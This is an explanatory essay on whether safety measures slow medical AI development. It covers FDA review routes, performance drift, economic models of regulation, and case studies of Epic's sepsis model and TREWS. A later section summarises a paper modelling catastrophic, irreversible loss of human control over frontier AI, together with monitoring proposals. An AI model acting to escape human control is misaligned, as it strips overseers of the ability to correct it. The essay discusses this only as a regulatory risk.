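# Do AI Safety Measures Slow Innovation in Critical Fields? The Evidence from Medicine

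## What counts as a safety measure and as speed in medical AI

Medical artificial intelligence is software that helps with diagnosis, treatment or the running of a clinic. Most of it now uses machine learning, in which developers fit the software's rules to past examples, such as thousands of X-rays labeled with a radiologist's findings, instead of writing the rules by hand. This software can fail in ways its developers did not foresee, so developers, hospitals and regulators test it, monitor it and restrict its use. These measures take time and money, and developers, regulators and clinicians disagree about whether the measures also hold back useful medicine.

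In October 2025 Harrison.ai, a company that makes radiology software, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, to exempt four types of radiology AI from review before sale, under certain conditions. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company cited an "innovation gap" between the US and elsewhere. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency held that a company's earlier clearance does not prove it will develop and test its next product well, and that most of the 45 or more public comments also opposed the exemption. On 16 September the FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of the agency's device notices, listed another notice about exempting the same kinds of software, but it is unclear from the title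 whether the agency was formalising its refusal or reconsidering it.

Medicine is a good place to look for an answer. When a diagnostic program errs, a particular patient may go untreated or have an operation for nothing, so there is harm to count. There are also records to count it in: Stern (2022), in *The Regulation of Medical AI*, describes how US law obliges manufacturers and hospitals to report harmful events involving devices, and how the FDA publishes a summary of each device it lets onto the market. And the level of scrutiny differs hugely between products, which gives researchers something to compare. Some systems go through clinical trials. Most never come before a federal regulator at all, as the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen says in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*

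### The safety measures, in the order a product meets them

A safety measure is any step meant to make a system dependable or to limit its harm. A product that went through all the main ones would meet them in roughly this order:

- External validation means testing a model on data from places or periods that played no part in building it. A team that built an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from one hospital's records tries it on the records of another.
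- Silent deployment means running the system on live patient data without letting its output affect care. A stroke program reads every brain scan as it comes in, but only the research team sees the results.
- A clinical trial compares patients treated with the system and patients treated without it. Half the women at a screening centre have their mammograms read with software and half without, and the researchers count the cancers found in each group.
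- Premarket review is a regulator's examination of a product before its maker may sell it. The maker of a program that spots bleeding in the brain sends the FDA its test results and answers the reviewers' questions.
- Staged rollout widens a system's use or independence step by step, each step depending on results so far. A hospital switches on a sepsis alarm in one ward and adds a second only if nurses can cope with the false alarms.
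- Postmarket monitoring checks how the product performs after release. A cancer centre compares the software's outlines of tumours each month with the outlines that its doctors finally signed off.
- Change control governs what happens when the maker wants to alter the product. Before a retrained heart-rhythm program replaces the old one, the maker shows that it does no worse on a fixed set of recordings.

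Few products meet all seven, and regulators can shift effort from one to another. In August 2026 the FDA published a non-binding discussion paper on devices built on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the evidence it describes ranges from tests on past patient data, through silent ("shadow") deployment, to a full prospective study only where the case warrants one. The law firm newsletter Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) highlights another idea from the paper, which is to accept more uncertainty before release in return for heavier monitoring afterwards. Under this approach, products would reach patients earlier, and more of the evidence about their faults would come from patients already exposed to them.

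### Three measures of speed

"Speed" can mean three different times, and a single safety measure can shorten one while lengthening another. Time to first use runs from the start of development until someone uses the system on real patients. Time to update runs from when an improved version is ready until it is put into use. Time to shown benefit runs until there is good evidence that the system helps patients or clinicians. Doctors use some products every day even though nobody has shown that they help.

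A hypothetical program flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its maker takes 12 months to build it and the regulator takes 6 months to review it, so hospitals start using it in month 18. It raises far too many false alarms, but doctors need 6 months to establish this. The maker corrects the program within days, and the new version then spends 6 months in review. An 18-month trial starts in month 30 and shows a benefit in month 48.

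Suppose instead that the maker runs the program silently in two hospitals for six months before applying for review. Staff there compare its output with the radiologists' reports and notice the false alarms, which the maker fixes before applying. This delays first use to month 24, but the trial can then begin at once and produce its result in month 42. If the maker also spends two months on a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which sets out future updates for the regulator to authorise in advance, first use and the trial result each come two months later, but each covered update reaches hospitals in perhaps one month rather than six.

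| Invented product | Time to first use | Time to update | Time to shown benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | 18 months | 6 months | 48 months |
| Silent deployment added | 24 months | 6 months | 42 months |
| Silent deployment and a change plan added | 26 months | 1 month | 44 months |

Silent deployment saves time only if there is a fault to find. If the program had worked properly from the start, a trial could have begun in month 18 and finished in month 36, and six months of silent deployment would have delayed both the program's first use and evidence of its benefit. Whether a safety measure saves time therefore depends largely on how often it finds problems that would otherwise have appeared in use, and on how long they would have taken to appear.

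### Device classes, routes to market, and software outside the law

In the United States, the amount of review a medical device faces depends mainly on its class, under a system Congress created in 1976. The statute defines a device, roughly, as any article for diagnosing or treating disease that does not work through chemical action in the body. Software can qualify.

Class I covers the lowest-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, bandages and surgical masks. Their makers must follow the general controls, which apply to all devices unless a regulation exempts them, according to FDA's *Regulatory Controls*. They usually don't need to submit anything before selling. Class II covers moderate-risk devices and adds special controls, which are requirements for particular types of device. The usual route to market is 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show "substantial equivalence"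 to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. According to Stern, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technology or different technology that raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, with data showing that the device is as safe and effective. A maker can often meet that test without a new clinical trial.

Some moderate-risk devices have no predicate because nothing like them exists. Their makers can use the De Novo route, which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective in its own right. A device authorized this way can serve as a predicate for later products. Class III covers high-risk devices, including those that sustain life or go inside the body. Except for a few old devices, these need premarket approval (PMA), the strictest route, which normally requires clinical studies.

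Software that is itself the device, unlike software that runs a CT scanner, typically falls into Class II. The scheme was designed for hardware and fits this software awkwardly. Stern explains that a manufacturer cannot amend an existing 510(k) clearance, so a change that significantly affects clinical function has traditionally required a new submission, even when it makes a diagnosis more accurate. This rule affects time to update far more than time to first use.

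Much medical software does not, in practice, have to meet the FDA's device requirements. Programs that schedule appointments or help doctors write up their notes rarely count as devices. Section 520(o) of the Act excludes further functions from the definition, including certain decision-support software whose reasoning a clinician can check independently. The FDA has also chosen not to enforce the requirements for some low-risk products that do meet the definition, a policy it calls enforcement discretion.

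When no regulator reviews a medical algorithm, vetting it is left to hospitals. Cohen told the Harvard Gazette that, according to people in large hospital systems, properly vetting one complex algorithm, including how staff will use it, costs $300,000 to $500,000. Many small hospitals cannot afford that, so they either go without the software or use it without anyone having checked it on their own patients.

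### How many AI devices the FDA has authorised

Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices as of its latest update in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA, so about 96 per cent reached the market by showing equivalence to an older device. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the total. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, give a lower figure of over 1,500 as of June 2026, and the September additions probably explain the gap.

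*Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (GigHz, 2026) reports an average of 1.8 authorisations a year from 1995 to 2014 and 264 a year from 2023 to 2025. GigHz is a software company, and its founder led the analysis. Authorisation permits a company to sell a device, so these counts do not show how many hospitals use the devices or whether patients do better. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices is also incomplete. MedTech Dive, a trade publication that tracks the list, notes that the FDA compiles it from product codes and device summaries and sometimes adds older devices later.

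### Why a model that passed its tests can fail elsewhere

Performance drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or practice diverge from the training data. Statisticians distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or its patients grow older. In concept drift, the link between inputs and outcome changes. For example, doctors may once have ordered a certain blood test only when they suspected sepsis, but now order it for everyone. A model that treated the order itself as a warning sign will then raise alarms over healthy people, even though the patients haven't changed.

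Moving a model to another hospital can produce the same mismatch overnight. Afdideh and colleagues measured how much patient records differed between two hospitals, using public data from a sepsis-prediction contest. They compared new batches of patients with a reference sample from one hospital on 34 variables, using a standard test for differences between distributions, corrected for the number of comparisons. The resulting score distinguished the two hospitals' batches with a ROC-AUC of 0.82 at 25 patients a batch, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and perfectly from 100 patients upwards. At the alarm threshold they had set beforehand, batches from the first hospital set off no false alarms, but it took batches of about 500 patients to detect the second hospital every time. A small unit might take months to see that many patients.

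This score detects only covariate shift, so it can indicate that the patients look different but can't establish that the predictions have got worse. The researchers leave concept drift for later work. They also retrained their sepsis model on deliberately corrupted data. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, fell from 0.824 to 0.428, while its ROC-AUC, the figure developers most often advertise, fell only from 0.919 to 0.912. Anyone checking only ROC-AUC would have approved a model that missed more than half the cases.

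Some failures come from conditions in the hospital rather than from the data. Cohen points out that results can differ widely between hospital systems because of staffing, training and users' experience. For example, an alarm that helps in a well-staffed ward may not help where no nurse is free to answer it.

The US adverse-event reporting system does little to detect gradual loss of accuracy in AI devices. Afdideh and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Babic and colleagues of 943 adverse-event reports on 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event, so it is not recorded in the database. A device with no reports may be working well or may not have been checked.

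### What would count as evidence of a trade-off

Evidence of a trade-off between safety and speed must show that a safety measure made a medical AI tool more dependable and that the tool came into use later than it would have without the measure. A long gap between invention and use is not enough, since companies also spend that time raising money and negotiating with hospitals.

The FDA's refusal of the Harrison.ai petition shows how hard the comparison is. According to Carey, the agency looked at the 510(k) submissions it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection and diagnosis. It had put every one of them on hold, each time for reasons that included faults in the testing methods or the results, and in many cases the maker already had an authorisation for similar software. The length of each hold can be measured, but its effect depends on what would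 have happened without review. Flawed software might have reached radiologists sooner, in which case the delay was needed to stop it. The makers might have met the same faults after release and lost as much time fixing them, in which case the hold may not have delayed shown benefit at all. Or the software might have been sound and only the testing poor, in which case patients waited for better evidence about a product that would have helped them anyway. The holds are good evidence against the petition's premise that experienced makers can do without review, but they don't show which of these possibilities is true of most products.

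Better evidence comes from comparing similar products under different rules, such as before and after a change in the law or in two countries. Even then, the products or countries may differ in other ways. Stern's earlier research linked PMA to longer approval times for the first maker to enter a new device category, but PMA devices are also riskier and harder to test, so the route cannot explain all of the extra time. An "innovation gap" between countries may reflect how each one pays for radiology. The rapid growth of the FDA's list shows that review has not stopped development, but not how many more devices there would have been without it. These figures also omit products that companies abandoned because they could not afford the testing, and the patients whom those products would have misdiagnosed.

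## Why safety work might slow development, and why it might not

Economists encountered the problem of missing products in the drug market long before medical AI. In 1962 Congress began to require FDA approval of every claim that a new drug works. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that the expense of complying with the law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs. He also found that patients lost far more from the effective drugs that never appeared than they saved by not buying useless ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

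*Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a page on a website critical of the agency, reports that companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before 1962 and 16 a year afterwards, whereas Peltzman's model predicted 41 for the later period. Peltzman also found little evidence that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen. The gap of 25 drugs a year measures the effect of the 1962 law only if the model captured everything else that changed in drug research during the 1960s. Peltzman also treats the law as a guard against wasted spending, so his estimate has less bearing on measures meant to prevent injury. The law was also demanding, because makers had to show that a drug worked before first use. The makers of most AI devices do not have to do this under 510(k).

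*Peltzman Revisited*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, covers two recent cases in which regulators eased the rules. After they lowered barriers for generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. According to the paper's model, this discourages innovation, presumably because cheap copies reduce the expected earnings from inventing new drugs, but consumers gained more than they lost. The second case, faster approval of vaccines in 2020, brought very large net benefits. The economist Parker Rogers has looked for similar effects in older medical devices for which US regulators relaxed the rules.

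Safety review might instead encourage development by making buyers more confident. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, model a regulator that decides whether to let a product onto the market after seeing the results of unbiased experiments. This kind of approval can raise consumers' confidence by obliging firms to produce good information and by keeping some of the worst products off the market. For example, a hospital that knows three of the ten stroke programs on sale are poor, but not which three, may buy none of them. If review removes the poor ones, the hospital may buy, which gives firms a better reason to develop such programs.

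Review can also spare buyers some checking. If a hundred hospitals each spent $300,000 vetting the same complex algorithm, the low end of Cohen's range, they would spend $30 million in total. A regulator could do part of that work once, although hospitals would still need to check the program on their own patients. The claim that greater confidence leads to more products is theoretical, whereas Peltzman used counts of actual drugs. Both effects can occur at once, and the balance probably depends on how well buyers can judge a product themselves. A small company with a narrow market may never recover the cost of review, however much hospitals trust the result.

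Others hold that whether safety work slows development depends on the measure, how mature the product is and who bears the harm. One group of researchers has expressed a version of this view mathematically.

### A race between safe and unsafe developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two teams racing to be first with a new technology. The model is meant for AI, but the paper also mentions drug companies that cut corners in clinical trials. The race takes *W* rounds on average. In each round, a safe team pays for precautions and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe team skips them and advances at a higher speed, *s*. Both earn a little along the way, and the winner takes a large prize. If an unsafe team wins, a disaster wipes out all its gains with probability *p*. Teams tend to copy whichever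 strategy has been earning more.

When the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, those earnings can be ignored. Two safe teams share one prize every *W* rounds, so each gets half. Two unsafe teams finish *s* times as fast but keep the prize only with probability 1 − *p*, so each gets *s*(1 − *p*)/2. An unsafe team racing a safe one always finishes first and gets *s*(1 − *p*), while the safe team gets almost nothing. The table shows the results for *s* = 1.5, in prizes per *W* rounds.

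| Risk of disaster | Each of two safe teams | Each of two unsafe teams | An unsafe team racing a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

At a 20 per cent risk, the teams do better as a group if they all skip the precautions. At 50 per cent, each team gains by skipping them, although both would be better off if neither did. At 90 per cent, a team that skips them loses far more against a safe rival (0.15 instead of 0.50) than it gains against an unsafe one (0.08 instead of almost nothing), so safe work tends to spread. In general, the teams do better as a group with unsafe work when the risk, *p*, is below 1 − 1/*s*, and safe work spreads by itself only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, these cut-offs are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues argue that intervention is needed only between them.

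They first let safe teams penalise unsafe ones. A penalty slows both the unsafe team and the team that imposes it, which has to spend effort on reporting misconduct, for example. Between the cut-offs, penalties generally reduce unsafe work, even when they slow both teams equally. If a penalty is severe enough to stop the offender altogether, safe conduct prevails throughout the range. Below the lower cut-off, penalties that slow the offender a lot and the punisher only a little also suppress unsafe work, but this leaves the teams worse off, which the authors call over-regulation. In the 20 per cent row, switching from unsafe to safe work reduces each team's return from 0.60 to 0.50.

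A safe team can reward another safe team by helping it, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge, but this slows the helper. Suppose the help adds 0.5 to the receiver's speed and takes 0.2 from the giver's. Two teams that help each other then both advance at 1.3 while taking every precaution. By the model's formula, such teams can compete with unsafe ones once the risk passes 0.71, instead of 0.78. Help achieves nothing if it slows the giver more than it speeds up the receiver. Rewarding also stays rare because a safe team does even better if it accepts help and gives none. But rewards do not suppress unsafe work at low risk, so Han and colleagues consider them the safer choice when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is. Where the risk is known to be high, they favour strong penalties, and they give medical products as an example.

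That advice fits medicine better than the model does, because the model leaves out harm to patients. In the model, a disaster wipes out the unsafe team's own gains and harms nobody else. At a 20 per cent risk of disaster, two unsafe teams together keep 1.2 prizes in the time that two safe teams win one, and they cause 0.3 disasters on average. If each disaster also did patients as much harm as one prize is worth, the unsafe teams' total would fall to 0.9, less than the safe teams' one. Including that harm lowers the lower cut-off from one in three to one in six, so some of what is over-regulation in the model would be worth having.

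A regulator who wanted to punish unsafe work only where it does damage would need to know both the risk and the time saved by taking it. Early in a technology's development, there is little data on either. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting teams pledge to work safely and penalising only those that break the pledge. Teams that decline to pledge may take risks openly. In the model, this avoids over-regulation at low risk and gives better safety than penalties alone in the range where the teams' private and shared interests conflict. In medicine, though, a company that declined the pledge would be taking risks with patients who had no say in its decision.

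### When testing pays for itself in time

In the race model, safe work is slower by assumption. For a single product, it need not be slower once the time spent repairing failures is counted. The following condition illustrates this with invented figures.

A maker can release a product after *T* months. It then has a probability *p*₀ of failing in use, in which case the maker needs *R* months to rebuild it. The expected time to a working product is *T* + *p*₀*R*. Testing adds *d* months before release and lowers the chance of failure to *p*₁, so the expected time becomes *T* + *d* + *p*₁*R*. Testing therefore saves time when

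*d* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*R*.

Suppose a product takes 6 months to build, has a 40 per cent chance of failing and would take 12 months to rebuild. Without testing, the expected time is 6 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8 months. If three months of testing cuts the chance of failure to 10 per cent, the expected time falls to 9 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2 months. If rebuilding takes only 6 months, the expected time is 8.4 months without testing and 9.6 months with it, so the same testing slows development. In this example, testing reduces the expected time only if rebuilding takes more than 10 months.

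The same formula applies to the collapsed-lung program from the earlier example, where *p*₀ was 1, *p*₁ was 0, *R* was 12 months and *d*, the length of the silent deployment, was 6 months.

This comparison covers only the time to a working product. Testing still delays first use, from month 6 to month 9 in the invented case. The formula assumes that the rebuilt product works. If it can fail as often as the original, and a maker who tests has to test again after each rebuild, the case for testing is stronger. With a 12-month rebuild, the expected time to a working product is then 14 months without testing and about 10.7 with it. With a 6-month rebuild, it is 10 months either way.

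The formula does not include harm to patients. When rebuilding takes 6 months, skipping the test saves 1.2 months on average but raises the chance that the product fails on patients from 10 to 40 per cent. Whether the time saved justifies the added risk depends on what a failure does, which can range from the nuisance of a crashed scheduling program to a death when a stroke program misses bleeding.

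Rivals can also change the maker's decision. If hospitals sign long contracts with the first company to release, a company may release at month 6 even though testing would give it a working product sooner. The race model describes this pressure. A maker may also run out of money during the three months of testing and give up. Peltzman tried to measure this kind of loss in drugs.

For medical AI, the most important omission may be failures that nobody notices, because a maker rebuilds a product only after learning of a fault. If half of all failures go unnoticed, the test in the 12-month case appears to save 0.3 × 12 × 0.5 = 1.8 months of rebuilding, less than the 3-month delay it causes, although the product fails just as often as before. US adverse-event reports miss gradual loss of accuracy, so makers of medical AI could easily underestimate how much time testing saves. Better monitoring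 after release would correct the estimate. It would also make untested products look slower to develop, since their makers would have to repair faults they now never hear about.

### Whether speed, novelty and safety must conflict

In *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that no choice of test can escape the trade-off for open-ended AI systems, which keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. An example is a program that proposes one scientific hypothesis after another without a fixed goal. The researchers claim that such systems face a trilemma between speed, novelty and safety, a conflict they call "structural rather than accidental", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. By speed they mean the rate at which the system produces new things.

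Their formal definitions do not establish this. They define novelty to mean that, for an observer who stops learning today, some later output will always be harder to predict. That makes it difficult to certify the system permanently. But an unpredictable output need not be harmful, and they acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a failure of alignment with human values. Their definition also requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting, which gives a supervisor some chance of keeping up. The definition has no term for the rate of production, so it can't show that working faster makes a system less safe.

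Their evidence is the growth of OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, and its public library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in that library. This shows that a fast-growing system can have poor security. A slower launch might have left fewer vulnerabilities, or the same number for longer, but there is no comparison to show which.

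It is easier to defend the weaker claim that developers have to trade one quality for another only once they have made every easy improvement. Before that point, a better automatic check can make a system both faster and safer. Sheth and colleagues propose research on such checks, including simple monitors that screen every output and pass only the worrying ones to a more expensive reviewer. They concede that putting safety first might slow progress in their field, but argue that finding risks early could prevent heavier regulation later.

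Little of this applies to a program that reads chest X-rays, because its maker freezes the model before release and the program doesn't need to be original. The claim is stronger for AI that searches for new drugs. Sheth and colleagues suggest that both drug discovery and diagnosis may call for slower exploration and less novelty.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from computer security. Engineers in that field once released designs quickly and relied on secrecy to protect them. After attackers and researchers broke many such systems, the field slowed down. Engineers now spend more time defining what a system must withstand, testing it and planning for its failure. Many companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The US standards agency NIST chooses new encryption methods through multi-round contests, in which every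 entrant must publish its design so that others can try to break it. Hall and colleagues conclude that this kind of openness promotes innovation and is worth the delays it causes.

Part of the disagreement is about what speed means. Sheth and colleagues measure how fast a system produces new things, while Hall and colleagues mean how fast a field produces things people can rely on. A design that fails after release still counts as output on the first measure, but it is lost time on the second. In terms of the rebuilding formula, publishing a design brings in many testers at once, who may find more faults in the same number of months.

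Hall and colleagues base their argument on the experience of security researchers. Greater openness does not seem to have crippled the security industry, they note, but nobody has measured how it would have developed under secrecy. Openness is also harder to copy in medicine. A stranger can attack an encryption method using only its published description, but testing a diagnostic model takes patient records, which hospitals can't simply post online. Hall and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for AI in general, since a model's behaviour depends on training data that may be private. Developers of medical AI could more easily adopt another security practice, stating precisely what a product does not protect against. For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm could list the kinds of patients and wards on which nobody has tested it.

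### Fixing the risk or fixing the delay

The rebuilding formula assumes that the maker knows how much a test will reduce failures. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens when a regulator does not know this. It considers the most advanced general-purpose AI and the danger that humans irreversibly lose control of it. People who propose slowing its development tend to promise that the risk of catastrophe in any month will stay below a ceiling, and that each stage of development will arrive by a deadline so that a rival does not take the lead.

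In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, research that makes its AI more capable and research that makes it safer. Each fixed amount of knowledge gained from safety research halves the risk from every later system. Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and presents them as a scenario, not as estimates. At full speed, the critical period lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 more months, or 30 in total.

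Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so the company has to halve the risk nearly six times. Under the scenario's assumptions, each halving would take 2.9 months if the company put all its computing power into safety. The work would then take a little over 17 months in all, which fits within 30 months. But if safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, the work would take more than 30 months, whatever rule the regulator chose.

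Gan also describes a plan that does work if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed level. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety and then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the path with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety. At that level of productivity, the plan reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the company's services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

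A regulator can therefore promise to limit both risk and delay only if there is good reason to believe that safety research is productive enough. Its productivity must be at least 57 per cent of the assumed level, and 69 per cent is sufficient. Gan does not settle whether any rule would work between those figures. Without such assurance, a rule can fix only one of the two. A ceiling on risk holds the risk steady but lets the delay grow for as long as the research takes. A rule that fixes how the company divides its computers holds the dates steady, but the risk then depends on how well the research goes.

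Medical regulators face a milder version of this problem. They also don't know in advance how many faults a given test will find, but a diagnostic program makes its errors one patient at a time, so researchers can compare tested and untested products and learn how much the test helps. The FDA can then change its requirements, and it can recall a product it should not have cleared. Gan's regulator faces a catastrophe that can happen only once, and has to commit to a rule before learning how productive safety research is.

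Medical regulators can also hold back one product without delaying the others, whereas Gan's ceiling and deadline apply to all of a company's development. Medicine usually has no date after which a product is too late to matter. A program that detects strokes is still useful if it arrives a year late, though the patients it would have helped during that year go without it.

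## Sepsis warning systems in US hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals started using a program for predicting sepsis before anyone outside its maker had published a test of its accuracy. Researchers followed a second product, TREWS, across five hospitals, and the maker of a third, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, took it through FDA review. The dates of all three give some evidence on whether skipping safety measures saves time.

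In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026), in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, put the US toll at roughly 1.7 million adult hospitalisations and 270,000 deaths a year. Early signs such as fever and confusion also occur in many other illnesses, so doctors can miss sepsis for hours. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent rise in mortality.

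Hospitals use prediction models to detect sepsis from electronic health records. The current model from Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, scores every adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The score is based on age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication. When a score passes a threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alert, examines the patient and decides whether to order tests or antibiotics.

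A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, and dividing 1 by it gives the number of patients staff must check per true case. When a condition is uncommon, even a fairly accurate model produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 30 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, and a model flags 80 per cent of them along with 10 per cent of everyone else. It flags 24 patients with sepsis and 97 without, so staff check about five patients for each true case.

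### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its model in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted risk factors, with the weights kept small to avoid fitting chance patterns in the training data. The weights were the same at every hospital. The model came inside record software that hospitals already had, and hundreds adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. The researchers called this the first independent validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model's ROC-AUC was 0.63, compared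 with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the threshold Michigan had chosen, its sensitivity was 33 per cent and its positive predictive value was 12 per cent.

The NHLBI, the US institute for heart, lung and blood research, gives the counts behind these percentages. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations and the model missed 1,709 of them, so it caught 843. It flagged 18 per cent of all hospitalisations, or about 6,920, which left staff about eight patients to check for each true case. Over the study period, that comes to about 22 flagged patients a day, fewer than three of whom had sepsis, while another five with sepsis went unflagged. Staff would have had more interruptions than this if some patients set off several alerts, because these figures count each patient once.

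Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. How sepsis is defined affects the results. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study by Cull and colleagues that also used billing codes and found a ROC-AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

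The model also had a timing problem that billing codes do not explain. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards gives the doctor no new information. When Kamran and colleagues, whom Dutta's team also cite, counted only the scores from before treatment began, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the model's alerts in 2023, partly because of their workload.

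Epic released version 2 in November 2022, 17 months after the Michigan study appeared. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on their own records. According to Epic figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Michigan's own hospital, whose records had revealed the problem, relied on version 1 for its alerts until November 2024.

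The 2026 study covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Staff received alerts from version 2 while version 1 ran silently on the same patients. Across the health systems, the ROC-AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With thresholds set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, staff had to check about four to eight patients per true case with version 2, and seven to fourteen with version 1.

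In those figures, an alert counts as a success if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. When an alert counts only if sepsis follows within 12 hours, Wong and colleagues found that staff faced 21 to 35 alerts per case. The lower figures are useful to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, but a nurse deciding whether to act right away faces something closer to the higher ones.

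The 60 per cent sensitivity also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count result by then. The researchers left them out because Version 2 is unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave advance warning in about 42 per cent (0.6 × 0.7) of all sepsis cases there.

Version 2's live alerts may have made its results look better than they should. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. But the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, so a large distortion is unlikely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running version 2 without live alerts at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, from March to August 2024. They obtained a ROC-AUC of 0.89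 on the same definition, within the range from the live sites. On two other official definitions it was 0.85 and 0.94, so the result varied almost as much by definition as it had by hospital.

Epic now cites the 2026 study in its defence. A company spokesperson told Vaidya, a health technology reporter, that unfavourable results came largely from first-generation models and that Epic advises customers to validate the models locally.

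Neither evaluation of version 2 measured whether patients did better. For version 1, Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44 per cent lower after the alerts began. Dutta and colleagues consider this result highly prone to bias. Staff looking for sepsis may record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if the alerts save no lives.

### TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, came out of research at Johns Hopkins University. Suchi Saria, the professor who founded Bayesian Health to sell it, said in a statement reported by Healthcare Dive that the work behind it spans more than a decade. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a 285-bed hospital where TREWS had been running in the emergency department for 11 months by October 2018, so its use there began around November 2017. TREWS replaced a simpler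 alert that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria for inflammation and organ dysfunction.

Adams and colleagues published the main study of TREWS in 2022. It covered more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Among 6,877 patients who met the criteria for sepsis, the researchers compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent.

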